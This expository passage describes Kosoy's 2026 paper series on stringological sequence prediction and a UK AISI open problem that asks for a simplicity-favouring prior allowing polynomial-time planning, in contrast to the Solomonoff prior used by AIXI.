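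Kosoy published the first paper in the series *Stringological Sequence Prediction* in April 2026, the second in July and the third in September. Stringology is the study of algorithms that work on strings of symbols. The Solomonoff distribution, AIXI's prior over programs, is the classic ideal for the same task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence.

The problem that UK AISI takes from Kosoy's earlier work is an example of how the study of ideal agents is changing. UK AISI wants guarantees for agents that could run on real hardware, instead of for stand-ins such as a reasoner that uses the Solomonoff distribution. It therefore asks for a prior that still favours simple hypotheses but lets an agent compute its best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 bits, so an agent that had to try each one as a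 program would never finish, while a method whose number of steps grew as the cube of the length would need about a million. UK AISI mentions two of Kosoy's proposals as possible starting points, but says it knows of no prior work on the question.
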